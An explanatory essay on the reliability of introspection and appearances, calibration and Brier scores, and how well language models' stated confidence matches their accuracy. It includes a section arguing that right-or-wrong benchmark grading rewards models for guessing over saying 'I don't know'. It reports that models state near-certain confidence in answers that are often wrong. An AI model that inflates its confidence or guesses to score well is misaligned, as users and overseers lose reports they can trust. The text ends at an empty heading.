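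If a man says he chose a woman for her earrings, but the woman he chose wore none, he is wrong about his reasons and has probably forgotten which face he chose. He may still be right that the face in the photograph he is now holding looks attractive to him, and praising it may make it look more attractive. An experimenter could ask him to choose again, but if he picked the other face, that might mean either that he had stopped liking this one or that he had never liked it. Neither possibility would refute the claim that people are infallible about how things appear to them now.

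Philosophers often make a similar point with an older experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In the usual story, shoppers chose among identical stockings because of their position and then claimed that the chosen pair was silkier. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* notes that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper gives no examples of the reasons people offered and does not report that they had false beliefs about how the stockings felt. As far as the 1977 paper shows, some shoppers may have said that they picked at random.

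### Feeling full and denying blindness

A few experiments ask people about their present feelings. In a 2005 experiment by Brian Wansink and colleagues, some people ate soup from a normal bowl and others from a bowl that secretly refilled as they ate. The second group ate 73 per cent more, but twenty minutes later both groups gave broadly similar estimates of how much they had eaten and similar ratings of their hunger and fullness. Critics have found serious problems in much of Wansink's work, so the figures may be unreliable, but *The Evil Demon in the Lab* cites similar results from other researchers.

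The people with refilling bowls were wrong about how much soup they had eaten, which is a mistake about the world. Their ratings of fullness are more relevant to infallibility. They may have felt fuller than they said, because they judged their fullness by the bowl. Or how full people feel may depend on how much they think they have eaten, in which case they really did feel no fuller than the others. Checking whether they ate less at their next meal would not settle the question, because the stomach can reduce someone's appetite later without having made him feel fuller at the time.

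Some people who have gone blind deny it. In one of his letters, Seneca mentions Harpaste, a woman in his household who suddenly lost her sight. She did not know she was blind, and kept asking her attendant to take her somewhere else, saying the house was dark. Harpaste was wrong about her eyes and about the house, but she may have been right that things appeared dark to her.

The patients whom the neurologist Gabriel Anton described in the 1890s are a greater challenge to infallibility. Brain damage can leave a person blind but insisting that he sees. Such patients may bump into furniture and wrongly describe the clothes of the person in front of them. If one of them has no visual experience but believes that it looks to him as if the doctor is wearing a blue tie, his belief about a present appearance is false. Brain damage often affects memory and reasoning too, so these patients reveal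 little about how well healthy people introspect. But infallibility is the claim that such mistakes are impossible, so a single clear case would refute it.

It is hard to be sure that any of these cases is clear enough. The patient may have a vivid mental image of a blue tie and mistake it for sight. His description of the image could be accurate even though he is wrong about where it came from. Even if a scan showed that the visual areas of his brain were badly damaged, we could conclude that he has no visual experience only if we knew that nobody can have it without those areas. Much of our evidence for that comes from what other patients say.

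A defender of infallibility might also say that the patient does not introspect at all, but assumes he can still see because he always could, and makes up the details. On this view, he is like the man who takes ice for a hot poker because he expects to be burnt. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* answers this defence with an argument that also applies to the patient. Suppose he believes, by introspection, that he found out about his visual experience by introspection. If he did, his introspective belief about his experience was false. If he did not, his introspective belief about how he found out is false. So at least one of his introspective beliefs is false.

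This refutes the claim that *all* introspective beliefs are infallible. A philosopher can still claim that introspective beliefs about appearances are infallible, because how one arrived at a belief is not an appearance. But he must admit that people can be wrong about which of their beliefs are infallible, as Nancy was when she failed to single out a shade of red.

### Peels's defence, and the easier cases

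*The empirical case against introspection* (Peels 2016) replies to five arguments from psychological evidence. They concern differences between reports given in different ways, such as by speaking and by pressing a button; disagreements about whether dreams have colour; the weak connection between imagery and performance; people's ignorance of their ability to locate objects by echoes; and their failures to notice things and changes. Peels concludes that none of the five gives us good reason to abandon infallibility.

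Sorting the evidence by what people are wrong about supports this conclusion. People describe their dreams after waking, so any mistake is about a past appearance. People who can hear how near a wall is, but don't know that they can, have overlooked an ability. A person who presses a button for a faint flash but says aloud that she saw nothing may be more cautious when she speaks. But Peels also wants to defend the reliability of introspection, and that requires more than showing that the experiments fail to refute it. If we cannot tell whether participants misjudged their experience or had an unusual experience, we cannot count their reports as accurate either.

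Many philosophers hold that introspection is reliable about some states and poor about others. *Introspective Insecurity* surveys this middle view and other ways an optimist might answer Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel grants that people can hardly go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright red object straight in front of them, but he objects that judging introspection by such easy cases biases the result. Judging it by hard cases, such as the feel of joy and the edges of vision, biases the result too.

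Schwitzgebel thinks people are overconfident about their experience because nobody ever corrects them, which makes them careless. Joy does go uncorrected, since no parent can tell a child whether her joy is in her head or her chest. But parents do correct children who call a lemon sweet or a tomato green, which helps them apply the same concepts to tastes and looks. We should then expect people to be good at recognising strong tastes and bright colours, and worse at anything for which they have had no such training.

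Researchers could test cases between these extremes more directly. Suppose someone looks at a cross whose two lines are equally long, and a psychologist tells her that the upright one may look longer. Schwitzgebel thinks she could easily be wrong about whether it does. The psychologist could ask her to adjust the upright line until the two look equal. If she says the equal lines look equal but always shortens the upright one, this mismatch would be fairly good evidence of a mistake about a present appearance. Jackson could still reply, as he did to Ayer, that neither line definitely looks longer to her, or that the lines look different when she starts to adjust them.

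Even Schwitzgebel has to rely on imagined mistakes when the experience is of a bright colour. In a dream, a person may take a seal for her sister and notice nothing odd. He suggests that she might be just as confused in judging that she is experiencing red, when she is having no experience of colour at all. This seems possible, but no one could ask her about it until she woke up, and by then she would be relying on memory.

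## Appearances as evidence about the world, and calibration

Even if the man with the fever cannot be wrong about how the honey seems to him, his hostess cannot tell from this whether to put it in a cake. To decide, she needs either a principle about when people may assume that things are as they seem, or information about how often his sense of taste is accurate. Philosophers have mostly argued about the principle, while psychologists have studied how often people are right when they feel sure.

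### Trusting appearances until there is reason for doubt

Michael Huemer calls his principle phenomenal conservatism. In the version he defends in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it unless she has a defeater, meaning a reason for doubt. His Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Phenomenal Conservatism*, describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is evidence that the appearance is unreliable. If honey seems bitter to a man but everyone else at the table finds it sweet, he has a rebutting defeater. If he is eating alone and remembers that fever upsets his sense of taste, he has an undercutting one. Either way, the honey still seems bitter to him, but he no longer has much reason to believe that it is.

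Huemer uses "seems" broadly enough that it can seem to someone that there is a squirrel outside, that she ate cake at her last meal, that she is slightly thirsty, or that nothing completely blue is also red. He takes all of these to be experiences that represent something as being so. He distinguishes them from beliefs, because the lines of the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to someone who knows that they are equal, and from inclinations to believe, because a person who expects an illusion may never feel inclined to believe what appears to her. His use differs from the epistemic use of "seems", which implies such an inclination.

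On this view, the seeming itself justifies the belief, and the person need not believe anything about the seeming. A healthy woman who tastes the honey can be justified in believing that it is sweet without considering how it seems to her. If Huemer is right, people can learn about honey without being certain of any premises about appearances, so whether such premises could be false matters much less than C. I. Lewis thought.

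Laurence BonJour extended this kind of default trust to introspection and intuition but not to the senses. He held that a pain contains an infallible awareness of itself, but that a person can still misjudge what he feels, and that such a mistaken judgement is justified unless he has a special reason to suspect it. Huemer asks what could justify the judgement of a man who has an itch and, through inattention, judges that he is in pain. The man's infallible awareness is of an itch, which is no reason to believe that he is in pain. Huemer concludes that the judgement is justified only because it seems to the man that he is in pain, and that the honey's seeming sweet should then justify a belief about the honey in the same way. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that false introspective beliefs can be justified, but a philosopher who thinks that only direct awareness of a fact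 can justify such a belief will deny that the man has any justification.

Huemer also argues that people who reject his principle undermine their own position:

1. People's beliefs rest on how things seem to them, apart from cases such as wishful thinking, which nobody would call justified anyway.
2. A belief is justified only if what it rests on is a source of justification for it.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified.
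4. In that case, nobody is justified in believing that seemings are not a source of justification.

As Huemer acknowledges, this does not directly show that his principle is true. It also leaves room for the view that only *some* seemings justify beliefs, for instance those with a respectable origin. Huemer answers that the origin would then have to be part of why the person holds the belief, and that it usually is not, because she would believe the same thing if it seemed true to her for some other reason. But people often rely on things whose worth depends on facts they never think about. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because of how it looks, although it is worth something only if the central bank issued it. Peter Markie has similarly objected that a seeming may justify a belief only under certain background conditions.

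BonJour also wanted a reason to think that appearances are generally accurate. Huemer replies that if every source of justification needs evidence of its accuracy, then so does that evidence, and so on without end. He seems right that a person may believe some things without first having such evidence, but it can still be useful to someone who can get it.

### Appearances with a bad history

Markie imagines two people panning for gold, an expert who has learned to recognise nuggets and a novice who badly wants to find one. They look at the same pebble, which is gold, and it seems to both to be gold. Huemer's principle implies that both have some justification for believing that it is. McGrath, in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, agrees with Markie that this cannot be right, because wanting a pebble to be gold does not help anyone tell whether it is.

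In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, Siegel (2011) describes a similar case in which Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. Her belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes the look as further evidence that he is angry. This is cognitive penetration, in which a person's beliefs, wishes or moods change how a thing looks to her even though she is attending to the same thing in the same conditions. Siegel compares the case to gossip. If Jill tells Jack a rumour, and he forgets who told him and repeats it to her, it would be silly of her to count him as a second source.

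Cognitive penetration can also help people. A radiologist's training may make an X-ray look different to her, so that she sees a tumour where other people see only shadows. The trouble with Jill's experience must therefore lie in the particular belief that shaped it. Huemer's principle is supposed to hold in every possible case, so a single imaginary exception would refute it. Siegel's examples could therefore refute it even though she says they are probably not actual, and even though the Müller-Lyer lines show that a firm belief can leave an appearance unchanged.

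Defenders of the principle have mostly accepted that Jill's belief has some justification and tried to explain why this sounds wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Skene suggests that critics mistake Jill's own irrationality for irrationality in her belief. Chris Tucker suggests that she has justification but lacks something else that knowledge requires. Huemer compares her to a man who picks the wrong mushrooms and later hallucinates a rat in his kitchen, without knowing that the mushrooms are the cause. It seems reasonable for him to believe that there is a rat.

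Siegel discusses a related idea, that cognitive penetration is like being zapped by an outside force into having an experience. She objects that vanity, dogma and confusion don't merely happen to people, and that we often hold people responsible for them and for the beliefs that result. She also considers the suggestion that an experience only ever gives a small boost of justification, so Jill gains very little. But if that were so, seeing a jar of mustard in the fridge would not by itself give anyone much reason to believe the jar is there.

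Jill might have a defeater if she noticed that she always sees what she already believed. But she may not notice, and people without this fault also see what they expect most of the time. McGrath concludes that the principle is false as it stands and proposes limiting it to "receptive" seemings, which do not rest on anything like an inference. But Moretti, in *Cognitive Penetrability*, finds no serious difficulty for Huemer here.

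Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between Jill's position and that of someone listening to her. Suppose that Jack is angry on one day in five. Jill's friend Ann sees anger in his face on 80 per cent of the days when he is angry and on 10 per cent of the other days. If Ann reports that he looks angry to her, the probability that he is angry rises from 0.2 to

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.67

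Jack looks angry to Jill on 95 per cent of days, whatever his mood, so her report that he looks angry leaves the probability that he is angry at 0.2. Ann and Jill may both describe how he looks to them with perfect accuracy, but only Ann's report is evidence about his mood. Huemer may still be right that Jill, who knows none of this, would be unreasonable to doubt her own eyes, but a listener who does know it should ignore her report when judging whether Jack is angry.

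### Claims that seem true because they are familiar

Some misleading appearances do little harm because people know about them. For example, it seems obvious that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, but this principle leads to a contradiction. A set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Huemer says the principle still appears correct to him, but logicians do not rely on it.

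People find it harder to allow for an influence they don't notice. In the illusory truth effect, people judge a statement to be truer because they have met it before. In a typical experiment, participants read statements, such as trivia, whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of a mixture of these and new statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, repeated statements were rated 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 64 per cent of new ones.

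That figure already includes a correction for publication bias, since small studies with null results seemed to be missing from the literature. Many papers also left out numbers needed for the calculation, and different ways of estimating them gave averages between 0.35 and 0.44. The effect is therefore fairly well established, but its size depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement.

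| At first exposure | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Participants only read or listened | 0.47 |
| They did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| They judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| They had some sign that the statement was false | −0.18 |

The 0.10 is not clearly different from zero, and the negative figure means people rated repeated statements as *less* true than new ones. The rows come from different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways. The effect for news headlines was only 0.17. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between true and false statements, so repetition did not help people tell them apart.

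Suppose a false claim seems true to a woman only because she has heard it twice. Huemer's principle implies that she has some justification for believing it, provided that she does not suspect the cause. This may be more reasonable than it sounds. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that people's beliefs become more accurate when they give more credence to repeated claims from a source that is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. Such a source is less likely to make the same mistake twice than to repeat a truth. However, this reasoning fails if the second statement merely copies the first, as in Siegel's gossip circle.

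*The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) reports that repeating a statement also makes people more confident in their judgement of it, whether or not it is true. Someone who adds "and I'm quite sure of it" may therefore be sure because they have heard the statement often.

### Scoring stated confidence

The hostess could learn how far to trust her guest by recording what he says and how things turn out. She cannot do this if he says only "The honey seems bitter to me", so she needs him to commit himself on whether the honey is bitter, for instance by saying he is 90 per cent sure that it is.

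A speaker is calibrated if 90 per cent of the claims he makes with 90 per cent confidence are true, and likewise for every other level of confidence he uses. If he makes 100 claims with 90 per cent confidence and only 70 are true, he is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The expected calibration error extends this to speakers who use many levels of confidence. It sorts claims into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each group, and averages the gaps:

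ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |confidence_b − share true_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in group b, and N is the total number of claims. With a single group of 100 claims, the guest's expected calibration error is 0.20. The measure depends on the grouping, because opposite errors within a group can cancel. For example, a group might contain 50 claims made at 60 per cent confidence, of which 45 are true, and 50 made at 90 per cent, of which 30 are true. Average confidence and the share of true claims are then both 75 per cent, so the measured error is zero, although the speaker's confidence is off by 30 points at each level.

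The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does not require grouping claims. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles the score for yes-or-no questions, so scores from different sources are not always comparable.

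Each of the guest's 70 true claims carries a penalty of (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of his 30 false ones carries a penalty of 0.9², or 0.81. His score is the average penalty, (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25. If he had stated 70 per cent each time, it would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) ÷ 100 = 0.21. He would also have scored 0.25 if he had known nothing about the claims and stated 50 per cent every time.

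In general, if a share p of the claims is true and he states f for all of them, his score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

When p is 0.7, the first term on the right is 0.21, whatever probability he states. The second term is the penalty for the gap, here 0.2² = 0.04, and it is zero only when he states 70 per cent. He therefore cannot improve his expected score by stating a probability he does not believe.

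Calibration alone does not make a person's probability estimates useful. The person also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. One can measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three people make rain forecasts for the same 100 days. It rains on 24 of the 40 days that start with dark clouds and on 6 of the 60 that start clear, or 30 days in all.

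| Forecaster | Cloudy days | Clear days | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Clara | 90% | 30% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Alma always states the base rate, which is the overall share of rainy days. She is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who knows the climate learns nothing from her about whether it will rain today. Clara exaggerates and gets the same Brier score as Alma, but a listener who knows her record can correct her forecasts by reading 90 per cent as 60 and 30 per cent as 10. He then has all the information Ben could have given him. No such correction would make Alma's forecasts informative.

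### How well people's confidence matches the facts

People are often overconfident on general-knowledge questions. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They answered correctly about 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, but their average confidence was about 68 per cent. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein found that when people gave odds of a million to one that their answers were right, they were wrong between 4 and 10 per cent of the time.

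Some of this overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting reported that participants were overconfident by about 14 points on a typical set of general-knowledge questions. When the researchers instead drew pairs of large German cities at random and asked which had more inhabitants, average confidence and accuracy almost matched. Quiz writers tend to pick questions with surprising answers, and a person whose hunches are usually right will do badly on those. She may be like someone trusting her eyes in a museum of optical illusions. The choice of questions does not explain the million-to-one odds so easily, since a person who gives such odds should allow for the occasional trick question.

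Forecasting raises the same question about events that nobody can look up. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. Events they called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. Volunteers in a later tournament on world events did much better. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), by Don Moore and colleagues, found that they were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points over three years. Training reduced their overconfidence, but people who volunteer for years of scored forecasting are not typical.

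Professional weather forecasters have an even better record. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters stated a chance of rain, it rained very nearly that often. These forecasters make the same kind of judgement every day and find out within hours whether it rained. Tetlock's experts often waited years for an answer, and could then argue that they had been almost right.

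## How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Language models get a different kind of practice from weather forecasters. In pretraining, the first stage of making one, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, and a program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. This teaches the model how likely words are to follow one another, but gives it little practice in stating how likely its own answers are to be true, which is what a user wants to know.

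### Reading a model's confidence

Suppose a user asks a model which sugar is most plentiful in honey, and it answers "fructose", which is right for most honeys. To find out how confident the model was, a researcher can start with the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer. If it gave "fruct" a probability of 0.61 and then "ose" 0.99, the whole answer had a probability of about 0.6.

But fructose has other names. If the model also gave "levulose" and "fruit sugar" 0.1 each, and "glucose" the remaining 0.2, then it gave the right sugar 0.8 in total, and 0.6 is too low. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) describes the same problem in translation, where two good synonyms split the probability. Many companies also do not let users see these probabilities.

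The researcher can instead ask the question ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. If six answers are "fructose", one is "levulose", one is "fruit sugar" and two are "glucose", then eight of the ten mean the same thing, which gives a confidence of 0.8. Disagreement among the answers is often a good warning of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

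The easiest method, called verbalised confidence, is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model might give 95 per cent for the answer "fructose", for example. This works with any chatbot. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model its answer and asks how likely it is to be true.

For the honey question, the three methods give 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. A single question cannot show which figure is best, because one correct answer does not provide an accuracy rate to compare them with. Researchers therefore use hundreds of questions and calculate each method's calibration error and discrimination.

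### From early promise to a constant 95 per cent

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues reported that, for chatbots further trained on human feedback, verbalised confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities.

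Later tests of small models were much less encouraging. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports on seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Six of the seven stated at least 95 per cent confidence on more than 87 per cent of trials. Two never stated low confidence in over 500 trials. Replacing the number with ten categories of confidence did not help and disrupted the models' answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 13,121 of 15,000 responses gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100.

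In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. It stated near-maximum confidence 97.7 per cent of the time and was right 57.2 per cent of the time. Its discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. This is worse than Clara's exaggerated rain forecasts, because a listener could correct for her exaggeration. If a model's stated confidence is always 95 per cent, a listener can learn only how often it is right overall from its record.

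These experiments mostly used small models and asked for a number with little further instruction. Larger models and more careful questions give better results, though not always by much.

### Comparing the methods

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods of estimating a model's uncertainty from its output alone, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The table gives averages over three sets of open-ended questions: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage).

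| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons, answers and states a number | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| It expresses its uncertainty in words, which researchers turn into numbers | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| It divides 100 per cent among several possible answers | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| It states a number, averaged over five attempts | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| It divides 100 per cent, averaged over five attempts | 0.83 | 0.09 |
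| Researchers compare its answer with five others (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The way a model is asked for its confidence can greatly affect how well that confidence matches its accuracy. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B was right about a quarter of the time. Its calibration error was 0.64 when it stated a single number, but 0.20 when it had to divide 100 per cent among several answers and "none of the above", although its answers were no more accurate. Because the total is fixed, a model can give more to one answer only by taking from another.

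A method called DiNCo applies the same idea afterwards. Suppose a model is asked which sugar is most plentiful, and it states 95 per cent confidence in fructose and, in a separate judgement, 65 per cent in glucose. Only one can be the most plentiful, so DiNCo in effect divides 0.95 by the total of 1.6, which gives 0.59 for fructose. It then averages this figure with the agreement among repeated answers. Wang and Zhang found that combined methods of this kind did best overall on open-ended questions.

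Low calibration error can also reflect easy questions. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.01 when it stated its confidence once, but it was right 96 per cent of the time, so always stating 95 per cent confidence would have given about the same error. Its discrimination was only 0.68. On HotpotQA, where it was right 62 per cent of the time, its calibration error was 0.12. Averaging over five attempts raised its error on CoQA from 0.01 to 0.11, apparently because a few stray answers lowered its confidence on questions it nearly always got right.

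Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, obtained much better results from verbalised confidence. They put the same 99 TriviaQA questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Calibration error was 0.05 for Sonnet and 0.03 for DeepSeek, and discrimination was 0.94 and 0.96 respectively. Using agreement with three further answers as the measure of confidence gave lower discrimination, at 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.77 for DeepSeek. All three further answers repeated the mistake in two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors.

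Wang and Zhang's averages seem to favour comparing answers for agreement over using a single stated number, but their TriviaQA results suggest that this depends on the model. For Qwen3-4B, discrimination was 0.84 when comparing answers and 0.74 with a stated number, while for GPT-5-mini it was 0.72 and 0.79. Stated confidence may be more useful in more capable models, though two studies with different models and prompts cannot establish this.

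Meyer and colleagues also checked every apparent error by hand. Seven were correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight. A confident correct answer counts as overconfidence if the key is wrong, so mistakes in a test can make a model seem worse calibrated than it is.

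A model's stated confidence in the same answer depends on how one asks for it. Meyer and colleagues reworded the request, or asked for the probability that the answer was *wrong* and subtracted it from one. These changes moved between 4 and 9 per cent of answers across a threshold of 0.8. If a program sent every answer below 0.8 to a human checker, the wording alone would have changed whether those answers were checked.

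Language models can be underconfident. Marashian and colleagues asked Aya23 and Llama3-70B, which had translated English into five languages, how confident they were in particular words of the translations. When Llama3-70B's confidence didn't match its accuracy, it was usually too low. Labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain" gave smaller calibration errors for whole words than numbers did, 0.12 against 0.26 for Aya23 and 0.09 against 0.24 for Llama3-70B. But most words in these translations were correct, and no method was good at finding the wrong ones.

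### Why calibrated prediction leads to false statements

Pretraining does not seem to make models overconfident. OpenAI published charts in 2023 showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for some outputs and penalises it for others. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to the statements it treats as likely, but these make up only 0.6 of the text. Lowering all those probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions. If training has left no such easy improvement, the model must be roughly calibrated, at least in this limited sense.

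Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that models with this general kind of calibration will produce "hallucinations", which are plausible but false statements. Suppose that a large collection of text mentions people's birthdays, all correctly, and that 20 per cent of the mentions concern a birthday that appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20 per cent of future mentions will concern birthdays that are not in the collection. A calibrated model trained on the collection produces unfamiliar birthdays about as often as they occur in text, so about 20 per cent of the birthdays it produces will be absent from its training text. That text contains no evidence of which dates are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of these new birthdays will be false.

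The proof makes several assumptions:

1. Each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and the training text contains no errors.
2. The documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
3. There are many more possible falsehoods than facts.
4. The facts are arbitrary, so that after training every statement the model has not met is equally likely to be true.

With n training documents, the simplest version says that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

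share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

"Miscalibration" here is the gap between how often a model produces pieces of information and how often they occur in text. It does not depend on any percentage the model states.

The birthdays illustrate the reasoning well, but this version of the bound says nothing about them. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82, which is far more than the 0.2 it is subtracted from. The bound works better for facts such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why, because the possible falsehoods are vastly more numerous. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger version that allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". The term for falsehoods becomes 2 ÷ 364, and the last term becomes (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N for N training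 examples. With 100 million examples, 20 per cent of them seen once, and no miscalibration, the error rate must then be at least

0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments on how facts seen once, calibration and false statements are related. The numbers varied so much between models and kinds of data that the researchers drew only qualitative conclusions. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two consequences of the theorem: that a calibrated model must produce *some* falsehoods, and that it must produce them at roughly a certain rate.

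Kalai and Vempala did not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Later training can make a model produce fewer unfamiliar facts, though it also makes the model less calibrated in their sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never gives a false answer because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". A program that responds "I don't know" to everything would also avoid false answers, but it would be useless.

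A model's *stated* confidence can also be calibrated without the model making any false claims. If asked for a stranger's birthday, it could give each date a chance of about 1 in 365. The theorem therefore does not explain why models state 95 per cent confidence in answers that are often wrong.

The theorem also does not cover every error that models make. It does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented references to articles that many documents mention. Some errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one.

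### How grading rewards guessing

Developers could in principle train models to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to do so, because the tests they use to compare models count only right answers. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess's average score is its probability of being right. Even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore does better on average than "I don't know", which always scores 0. The same scoring favours "September 30" over "sometime in autumn", which is more likely to be true but would score 0.

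Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice, and SWE-bench, which requires working changes to software. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. They argue that a new test for hallucination would not change much if the main tests still favoured guessing. They published a version of this argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

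Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains overconfident percentages. A model that answers "fructose" and adds that it is 60 per cent sure loses no marks if the marker reads only the answer. Such grading therefore gives developers no reason to train a model to state either an inflated figure, such as 95 per cent, or the correct one. Other causes must explain why the figure is usually too high.

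Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main tests. Each question would come with a threshold t and an instruction to answer only if one is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right should then answer if its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

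p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, because the two terms containing pt cancel. Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t. Here is what happens if the model has a probability of 0.8 of being right about the honey:

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
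| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

(Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A cost of 2 goes with a threshold of two thirds.)

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The proposal differs mainly by including the threshold in the test and applying the rule to tests developers already care about. When the threshold is included, the same model can be best at every threshold, whereas a hidden threshold favors models that answer less often under some penalties and models that answer more often under others.

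The rule rewards a model for acting on well-calibrated confidence, but it does not make the model's confidence well calibrated. If a model states 95 per cent confidence on every question but is right on only 26 per cent of them, then at a threshold of 0.9 it would answer everything and score 0.26 − 0.74 × 9, or −6.4 points per question. It would score zero if it answered nothing. A single threshold also cannot distinguish a model that should be 91 per cent confident from one that should be 99 per cent confident, since both should answer.

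### Rewarding calibration in training

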